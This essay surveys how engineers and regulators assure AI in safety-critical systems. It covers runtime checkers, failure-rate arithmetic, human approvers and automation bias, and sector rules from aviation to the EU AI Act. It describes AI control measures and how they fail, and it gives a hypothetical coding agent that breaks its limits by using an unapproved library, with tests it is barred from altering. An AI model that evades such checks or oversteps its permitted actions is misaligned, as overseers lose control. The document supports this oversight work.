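Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on assuring systems that contain AI. In the dependability perspective, which they prefer, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which they can assure by conventional methods. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the AI itself good enough through training, testing and internal safeguards, and count those efforts as assurance. Most real projects fall between the two.

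Bloomfield and Rushby complain that work on trustworthiness often lacks a realistic assessment of the possible harm. For example, some developers speak of existential risk but offer evidence that would be too weak for aircraft software. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, also thinks that making the AI safer is necessary but not enough. He argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failures") that people can judge whether a particular use is acceptable without understanding every calculation. If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and steers towards another vessel, other parts of the system have to detect the error and intervene.

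The case for relying on a simpler, trusted checker is convincing when the checker can detect problems without depending on the AI's view of the world. When it can't, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the dependability perspective also needs some of the work on establishing that the AI itself is trustworthy.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose the heater's network does something dangerous once in 1,000 demands, and the checker misses one dangerous action in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is

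1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 30 million failure-free tests to support that figure directly. They could support the two separate rates with 3,000 such tests of the network and 30,000 of the checker.

Now suppose that 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a stuck pressure sensor that both rely on. The chance becomes

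1/1,000 × (1% + 99% × 1/10,000) ≈ 1/99,000

That is about 100 times worse. Improving the checker would hardly help, because even one that otherwise never failed would leave the chance at one in 100,000.

The claim of one in ten million therefore depends on showing that shared failures are extremely rare. To show that they make up less than 1% of the network's failures, engineers would need to see the checker catch about 300 failures in a row. If the network fails once in 1,000 demands, that takes 300,000 demands. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the checker would need to catch 30,000 failures in a row, which takes 30 million demands, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot feasibly validate independence at this level, though they can justify modest confidence in it.

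There is also evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and different programmers got them wrong.

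Engineers can reduce shared failures by giving the checker its own sensor and power supply. The plant's owner could also fit a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 2.8 bar and shares no sensor, software or power supply with the network.

False alarms limit how strict the checker can be. If the network produces 1,000 outputs a day and the checker wrongly rejects one good output in 10,000, the plant shuts down needlessly every ten days. Nuclear plants deal with this by using three layers. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system brings it back within a safe range if it strays, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system has the strongest assurance, but the other two layers keep shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for AI, with a second AI system in the middle layer.

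### Easy checks and hard ones

Checking is easiest when a program can detect a dangerous answer without working out the right one. The vessel's checker only has to detect that 2.6 bar is too high, without calculating the most efficient heater setting. A conventional navigation system can check that a drone stays inside a fixed block of airspace, whatever route it flies. Lean can check a mathematical proof without being able to find one.

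A limit may cover only part of the danger. An insulin pump can prevent a massive overdose by refusing any dose that would exceed the patient's daily maximum, but it would still allow a smaller dose when the patient's blood sugar is already falling. Choosing a fallback is also hard, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long. An aircraft in flight also can't stop if its controls fail, as a ship often can.

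When an AI system produces designs, the checker may be a simulator or an analysis tool. Bloomfield and Rushby note that such a tool can fail on an unusual design, as software built for symmetrical aeroplanes might fail on a lopsided one. Engineers may therefore be least able to check the AI's most original designs.

Diagnosis is even harder to check, because a program that could tell whether a diagnosis is right would itself be a diagnostic system. For bail, software could repeat the calculation with the defendant's race changed and reject the recommendation if the result differs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest such comparisons but regard them as weak evidence that the system is free of bias. The comparisons also don't show whether the defendant will turn up for trial.

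Sometimes the owner can change the task to make checking easier. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which doesn't need a sophisticated AI system to recognise other road users if it runs on its own fenced track.

### When the checker has to see the road

A car on a public street has no such track. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the software switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never correctly predicted her path.

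A checker that tested the car's planned movements against this picture of the road would have been of little use, even with perfect calculations, because the pedestrian's path was missing from the picture and the checker would have found no conflict with her. To protect her, it would have needed its own way of perceiving her.

Automatic emergency braking is a simple checker that already exists. It uses sensors to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes, and American rules will require it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Uber's car had a factory-fitted system of this kind, but the company had disabled it while its own computer was driving. Such systems also don't cover every danger. An official study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 types, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing systems helped somewhat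 against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

A checker that handles more of these crashes probably needs its own neural network. Its makers then have to show that this second network is reliable, which is the problem the checker was supposed to solve.

A second perception system is a partial answer. It can use different sensors, design and training data, and it can have an easier job. The main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the second detects only that something is there and moves the car into another lane. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is evidence that combined perception systems are more reliable than single ones, but that nobody can say how much more reliable in a particular case. Both networks may fail on the same unusual scene. Test sets probably didn't include a scene like the one in San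 Francisco where a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which dragged her several yards.

Developers can also restrict the car to certain driving conditions, called its operational design domain. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing this domain into small parts, each with its own simple checker. In slow traffic, radar and emergency braking might be enough, while on a motorway the checker could use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the speed. Another component would have to recognise which conditions apply. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could conceivably assure that component, but they offer no experiment to show it.

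These measures can make a car much safer, but they don't support a claim like one death in a billion miles. The case for accepting driverless cars in cities still depends largely on records such as Waymo's. The checker makes a much stronger case for accepting a driverless truck in a fenced mine, because the owner can keep people off the road and stopping is nearly always safe.

### A deterministic envelope for language models

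Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a similar approach for LLMs. The model can vary freely within a bounded stretch of work, which they call a deterministic envelope. Engineers fix the conditions that a result must meet before the work starts, and nothing the model produces counts as official until it passes an exit check against those conditions.

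Their example is a coding agent that must make payment software reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers) with a particular error. The new code must also pass all the old tests, and the agent may not add unapproved libraries, change files outside one folder, or alter the tests used to check its work. In one imagined run, the agent writes the code itself and passes. In another, it uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects the result even though the code may work. In a third, it writes different code that behaves the same way, and this also passes.

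In the example, if nobody has specified whether the software should accept IBANs in lower-case letters, two versions may treat them differently and both pass. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope can't protect a property the engineers forgot to check.

They suggest choosing the controls according to how easy a result is to check and whether its effects can be undone:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
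|---|---|---|
| **Effects can be undone** | Give the LLM plenty of freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, and sample or review them afterwards |
| **Effects can't be undone** | Check strictly before anything takes effect | Require human approval, or don't use an LLM in operation |

The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Mandl and colleagues describe it as conceptual and say nobody has yet evaluated their guidelines empirically. They cite measurements by Dhage, who ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks under several kinds of control. Restricting the agent's steps, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects on repeatability. When the software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran, most configurations became fully repeatable.

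Dhage's result shows that such checks can remove variation, but not that the results were right. It also doesn't test where to put the exit check, which is the proposal's central question.

The envelope suits code with good tests better than medical advice. Such advice is hard to check and a patient may act on it immediately, so it belongs in the bottom right of the table. Some coding tools already let a second model approve certain actions. Mandl and colleagues point out that this makes the exit check non-deterministic too, and they leave open the question of when anyone could rely on it.

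### The person who approves

Where no program can check the AI, a person usually does, and regulators often require this. ASTM also allows a human to act as the recovery function. But people fail too, and researchers have measured how often in several settings.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's habit of relying too readily on automated systems. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer aid that flagged events. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

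These were students, but experts are vulnerable too. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists might have made some of these errors anyway, but the difference is too large to ignore.

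If the AI fails once in 1,000 cases and the approver misses about half of its failures, as the most experienced group did, about one case in 2,000 goes wrong. A checker that misses one failure in 10,000 would reduce this to one in ten million. The experiment may overstate how well approvers would do in practice, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and someone who sees only one bad proposal in 1,000 has more reason to stop checking.

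The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct ones at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the bad advice. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

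People who approve an AI's output may also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study of 1,443 patients was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If using the AI caused it, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes will find them less able to do so over time.

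Practice alone isn't enough if the person has misunderstood the situation. In January 1989 an engine began to fail on a British Midland flight and smoke entered the cabin. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the pilots knew earlier versions of the Boeing 737, in which smoke would have pointed to the right engine, so they shut that one down, although several instruments correctly indicated the left. The left engine later failed completely, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. Bloomfield and Rushby think an AI adviser should address what the pilot wrongly believes as well as what is wrong with the aircraft. Their reasoning is plausible, but such an adviser is much harder to build than one that displays its confidence in an answer.

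Simpler precautions can also help. The approver can record a decision before seeing the AI's, as in Rosbach's study, and the plant's owner can limit the number of cases per hour. The owner should also measure how often the approver misses an error. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their staff inspect. The owner could similarly insert dangerous settings among the network's proposals, with a block that stops them from reaching the heater. If an engineer approves three of 20 such settings, the best estimate of her miss rate is 15%, but with so few trials it could be as high as about a third. The owner should then claim no more than a threefold reduction in risk from her approval.

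## What do regulators and standards accept now?

Engineers can calculate how much a test record, a runtime checker or a human approver reduces the risk, but a regulator or an independent assessor usually also has to accept their evidence that the risk is low enough. By October 2026, few regulators had finished rules written specifically for AI. Most applied older rules to it, published non-binding guidance, or were still reviewing comments on a draft.

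### Aviation

Conventional aviation software relies on reviewers being able to trace each requirement to the code. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (first version, August 2024) explains that they can't do this for a neural network, because nobody derives its weights from a requirement or can show that the weights together satisfy one.

The FAA therefore considers its existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for neural networks. It expects to keep the broader regulations, which require a maker to show that a system does its job and that its failures don't create an unacceptable hazard. There is no agreed way to show this for a neural network.

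*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to non-determinism, because tracing requirements assumes one output for each input. Non-determinism seems to be the smaller obstacle. The FAA describes "learned AI", its term for systems that stop changing before they enter service, as fixed and deterministic. Engineers can replay every decision such a system makes and still be unable to connect its weights to a requirement.

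The FAA treats "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation, as a research topic that may need new regulations. No one could approve each version before it flew, so the maker would have to assure the learning process. "Learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, is easier to assure because each version can go through safety assurance before release. The FAA's example of machine learning already in use is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard whose designers replaced hand-written scenarios with computed risk models. The installed system looks up its advice in fixed tables, so it always gives the same advice for the same encounter.

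The United States has no general method for approving learned AI. The FAA works out with each company what evidence is needed, in an "issue paper" for the project, and it wants to start where failures do little harm, such as on small drones and experimental aircraft. Observed results can provide much of the evidence for those uses. European guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours, and by the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without one would support that rate. But a catastrophic failure has to be about a million times rarer, so a clean record in minor roles is far from enough to justify a critical one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although its research ended in 2024.

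The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards general rules. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that makes decisions or acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that works with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal applies to systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI, which includes LLMs, for later.

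The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

EASA explores techniques in "concept papers" before it writes rules about them. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). In the previous issue, EASA said that the paper was not definitive guidance, but that an applicant and the agency could use it in a certification project in the meantime.

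EASA replaces the broken chain with "learning assurance". The applicant states what the system is for and the conditions it will work in, then shows that the training data represent those conditions. Tests must cover normal, abnormal and borderline cases. The applicant must also show that the network generalises, meaning it performs acceptably on cases it hasn't seen.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that EASA's objectives call for numerical bounds on generalisation. Suppose a network that looks for runways is wrong on 1% of 10,000 pictures, drawn at random from the conditions it will meet. A standard inequality puts its true error rate, with 95% confidence, below

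1% + √(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 2.2%

Cutting the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million pictures. Such a bound may be good enough for a landing aid that the pilot can check against the view from the window, but it is far too loose for a system that could crash the aircraft by itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives. Proofs can supply some of the missing evidence for small networks with numerical inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, but not for a network that has to recognise a runway in a photograph.

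EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, which fits the evidence on how often people approve wrong advice. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such applications, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Although pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, they would also have to take over when one of these systems failed.

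The aviation industry's own standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for guidelines on developing and assuring machine learning in aircraft, but the target is now December 2026. EUROCAE doesn't expect to publish the supporting information, or a study of what reinforcement learning would add, until June 2027.

### Industrial control

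On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice for power stations, waterworks and other plants. The agencies, which include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security centres of Australia and Britain, conclude that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

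The agencies' reason is that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and it may hallucinate and mislead operators. They list lack of explainability as a separate risk because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct. They also list weak audit trails as a risk, since a regulator may require a record of how the AI reached its decisions. They mention that LLM engineers build in randomness, but don't count this among the risks.

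The warning could therefore weaken as LLMs improve. If a developer could show that an LLM almost never gave a plant false information, the stated reason for keeping it away from safety decisions would be less convincing, even if nobody could interpret its weights. But this would be very hard to show for rare emergencies.

The agencies are more relaxed about small predictive models. Their examples of established and possible uses include models running inside local controllers to detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. They urge caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. They advise operators to limit such control unless a person is involved.

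They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The owner of the pressure vessel would set performance and safety limits, and switch back to the ordinary controller whenever the network crossed one. Emergency procedures would explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Logs would record the time, inputs and outputs, and keep the AI's actions separate from those of people and other machines.

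CISA and its partners want owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need, as it would for the valve. But none of the advice is legally binding.

### Functional safety

IEC 61508 is the stricter standard for the valve itself, and its Part 3 covers software. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system safety mailing list, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2025) wrote that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet Part 3.

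Part 3 is written for developers who design a program in modules, write down what each module has to do and test it against that description. A network trained to control the valve has no modules whose purpose anyone could write down, so its developers couldn't produce the required documents however well it performed. The current edition also lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2, the valve's level, and above. That entry is a smaller obstacle than the requirements for ordinary software, because it covers only one use of AI and a developer may still argue the case with the assessor.

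ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can build and check Class I technologies under existing safety standards. Class II technologies can't fully meet those standards, but other known methods can provide enough confidence in them. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. A one-unit network that compares pressure with a limit might fit Class I, because an engineer can work out the limit from the network's two numbers. A network that looks for leaks through a camera would be Class II at best.

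The report separately rates how the AI is used, on a scale from AI that forms part of the safety function to AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect safety. The same network could therefore be harmless when it plans fuel purchases but unacceptable when it controls a relief valve.

A technical report can't impose requirements, and Ladkin has published a critique of this one. In July 2025, many of the same specialists were writing a much more detailed successor, ISO/IEC 22440, on using "encapsulated" networks. Encapsulation puts the network inside a conventional system that limits the harm the network can do, as a runtime checker does. This would let the plant use a network to run the heater without claiming that the network meets Part 3. It would help much less with a leak-detecting camera, because no simple checker could catch the leaks it misses.

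### When an LLM writes the code

Ladkin says the quick answer is "no" when asked whether code written by an LLM can satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or the car industry's ISO 26262. He knows of nothing in these standards that provides for such code. IEC 61508 Part 3 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and an LLM's output might include a false claim that all of them have been met.

That is a good reason to reject a program supported only by the LLM's assurances. The objection is weaker if engineers review the LLM's draft and produce the documents themselves. The FAA holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they created the material. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output in a safety-related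 activity without such a check.

Under this approach, a dozen lines of LLM-written code could control the valve once engineers had reviewed and documented them, but a million unread lines could not.

### Road vehicles

The car industry has had to deal with unreadable perception systems for longer, because nobody has written a conventional program that recognises pedestrians well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by cars that are working as designed. For example, a camera system may overlook a pedestrian in low sun without having a fault in the ordinary sense.

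Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers set safety requirements for a car's AI component, choose data that cover the conditions it will meet, and test it. They then assemble the evidence into an assurance argument and keep collecting evidence once the cars are on the road. They can make that argument without a readable network or a proof.

Car regulations focus more on how well a car drives than on whether its decisions can be reconstructed. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, lets approved cars keep their lane without the driver's constant attention, originally at up to 60 kilometres an hour and now at up to 130. The car must record events such as when the system takes control, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records show whether the system or the driver was in control, but they don't contain enough to replay the neural network's decision. A broader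 UN regulation on automated driving, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer, tests and reports on vehicles in use.

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. As adopted, they allowed each manufacturer up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The rules include an indicative target of one death in ten million hours of operation, taken from current accident data. Supporting that figure with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 2.3 years of nonstop driving by 1,500 vehicles. A manufacturer can't collect that much data before approval, so the authorities also examine its safety case and processes and run their own tests.

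Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard leaves drunk drivers out of the comparison, but someone still has to work out how often a careful driver crashes. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

American car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and don't need federal approval before selling them. The standards don't include a driving test for software. The federal regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems and can order a recall. Some states also require permits. Waymo built its record under these rules.

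A state that accepts a car on the basis of its results relies on the operator to report them honestly and in full, because it has little other evidence. In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. About three weeks later, California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials said it had misrepresented safety information.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading images. In most cases, the maker showed that its device was as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Makers could show this largely with test results, often from stored scans, without having to explain the network's weights.

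Since 2016, American law has exempted software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. A program that recommends a drug and displays the guideline and the patient's test results might therefore avoid FDA review, while a neural network that finds tumours in scans needs evidence that it works. The law thus treats a doctor's review and evidence of performance as substitutes, which seems sensible as long as doctors have time to do the review.

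The FDA has also partly addressed the problem that retraining invalidates old evidence. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device. The plan describes future changes, how the maker will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

Suppose a neural network that finds tumours in hospital scans has to work with a new model of scanner. Its maker could have agreed with the regulator in advance to retrain it on 5,000 images from that scanner and to release the new version only if it finds at least 94% of the tumours in a separate test set. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The plan settles beforehand which tests the maker has to repeat, since the maker still can't rely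 on old test results for a new network. It doesn't cover a change that would give the device a different medical purpose.

The FDA has no separate approval route for generative AI. It consulted its digital health advisers about generative AI devices in November 2024, and about their use in mental health a year later, when it had not yet authorised any for that purpose. The usual tests work poorly for these devices. A tumour detector has one task, and testers can compare its results with biopsies, whereas conversations with a chatbot for depression can cover any subject, and the hosted model behind it may change without notice.

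The intended purpose also limits what the FDA regulates. A chatbot sold to diagnose chest pain is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain every day.

### Banking

Results provide clear evidence about whether a bank's trading model works. The bank predicts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, and under international rules this prediction is compared with actual losses over 250 days. With a correct model, losses would exceed the prediction on an average of 2.5 days. Up to four such days are acceptable, five to nine can mean that the bank has to hold more capital, and ten or more lead regulators to presume that the model is wrong. A correct model would produce ten or more in fewer than one in 3,000 such periods.

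American regulators, however, expect more than a good record. In guidance from 2011, they told banks to check that a model's method made sense, to keep monitoring it, and to have competent people who hadn't built it challenge it. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the general approach but doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

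Despite the exclusion, a bank may use an LLM to help with loan applications. It remains responsible for the consequences, but the regulators haven't told it which evidence would satisfy them. Oddly, they set detailed expectations for a simple statistical model that predicts defaults but only general duties for an LLM, which is much less predictable.

An American lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant specific reasons, or explain how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't reach the required score. A bank therefore can't lawfully use an unreadable model, even one shown to predict defaults well, unless it can identify the main factors behind each refusal.

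### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that scores people for credit, helps judges apply the law, or acts as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The Act doesn't require these systems to produce identical outputs, have readable weights or come with proofs.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, which is at least six months unless other law sets a different minimum. Logs kept for only six months could be deleted before a defendant's year-long appeal ends. The logs also don't guarantee that a decision can be reproduced, because the Act doesn't require providers to keep a working copy of every old model for the people it affected.

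Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently over their lifetime. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act leaves the required level to standards and judgement, because no single figure could suit both a system that scores credit and one that controls a gas valve. An LLM that varies its wording could comply, as long as the variation didn't make its performance unacceptable.

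The duty of human oversight is more specific. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions their tendency to rely too much on the system's answers. A stop button alone wouldn't meet this duty if the person overseeing the system couldn't tell when to press it. People subject to certain high-risk decisions can also demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

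None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Pressure equipment has its own safety law, so a network that acted as a safety component of the vessel would generally fall under the later date.

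Aircraft and cars mostly stay under their own rules, which must take the EU AI Act's requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly for this reason.

### Where results count as evidence

These differences may arise because regulators accept results as evidence where failures are frequent, reversible and well reported. Banking fits this well, because trading losses occur every day, the bank has to record them, and it can hold more capital while it repairs the model. An example in the CISA guidance also fits, in which a plant uses AI to predict generator failures. The stated risk is that someone replaces a part too early, and the plant can judge the system by whether downtime falls by 25%.

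Medicine and road traffic fit only partly, because they produce enough errors to count but fatal errors cannot be reversed. Road crashes leave damage, police reports and insurance claims, but a missed tumour may be found a year later in a different hospital, where no one connects it with the software. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reported on the public documents for 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Fewer than half gave detailed results of performance studies, and only 9% described a prospective study for monitoring the device after it went on sale. The FDA therefore accepts evidence from results in a sector where reporting is often poor.

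Aviation is the clearest exception in the other direction, because regulators won't accept a critical aircraft system on its record alone, even though few industries investigate and share their failures as thoroughly. A failure rate of one in a billion hours is too low to measure before the system enters service, and good reporting can't make up for that. How often failures occur therefore seems to matter more than whether anyone can undo them.

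What regulators accept probably also depends on what the AI replaces. Drivers and radiologists already make mistakes at a rate that researchers can measure, which gives regulators a human error rate for the AI to beat. A neural network in a flight computer or a valve controller would replace software that already meets a much stricter standard. Some of the differences between industries' rules also have little to do with AI. American carmakers, for example, have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s.

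| Sector | Still demanded | What may replace the rest | Excluded or unsettled | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Behaviour that stays fixed between approved versions | Representative data, error bounds, robustness tests, monitoring | Systems that learn in flight; generative AI; a general route for the most critical roles | EASA's proposal not yet final; the FAA decides project by project |
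| Industrial control | Logs, and explanations where possible | Staged tests, human involvement, return to conventional control | LLMs making safety decisions | Voluntary guidance |
| Functional safety (IEC 61508) | Readable software that engineers can trace to requirements | A conventional system around the network | A deep network as the safety function itself | Part 3 in use; specialists were drafting ISO/IEC 22440 in July 2025 |
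| Road vehicles | Event records, but no readable or proven network | Safety case, driving tests, crash record | Driving outside approved conditions | EU rules in force; full British scheme planned for 2027; US makers certify themselves |
| Medicine (US) | A basis that doctors can review, if the software is to escape device rules | Clinical test results and agreed plans for changes | No separate route for generative devices | Device rules and change-plan guidance in force |
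| Banking (US) | A sound method, and specific reasons for refusing credit | Comparison with outcomes and independent challenge support the method but don't replace the reasons | Generative AI and agents outside the model-risk guidance | Guidance revised in April 2026 |
| EU high-risk uses | Logs, output that users can interpret, human oversight | Stated accuracy and evidence of robustness | Some uses, such as predicting crime from profiling alone | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
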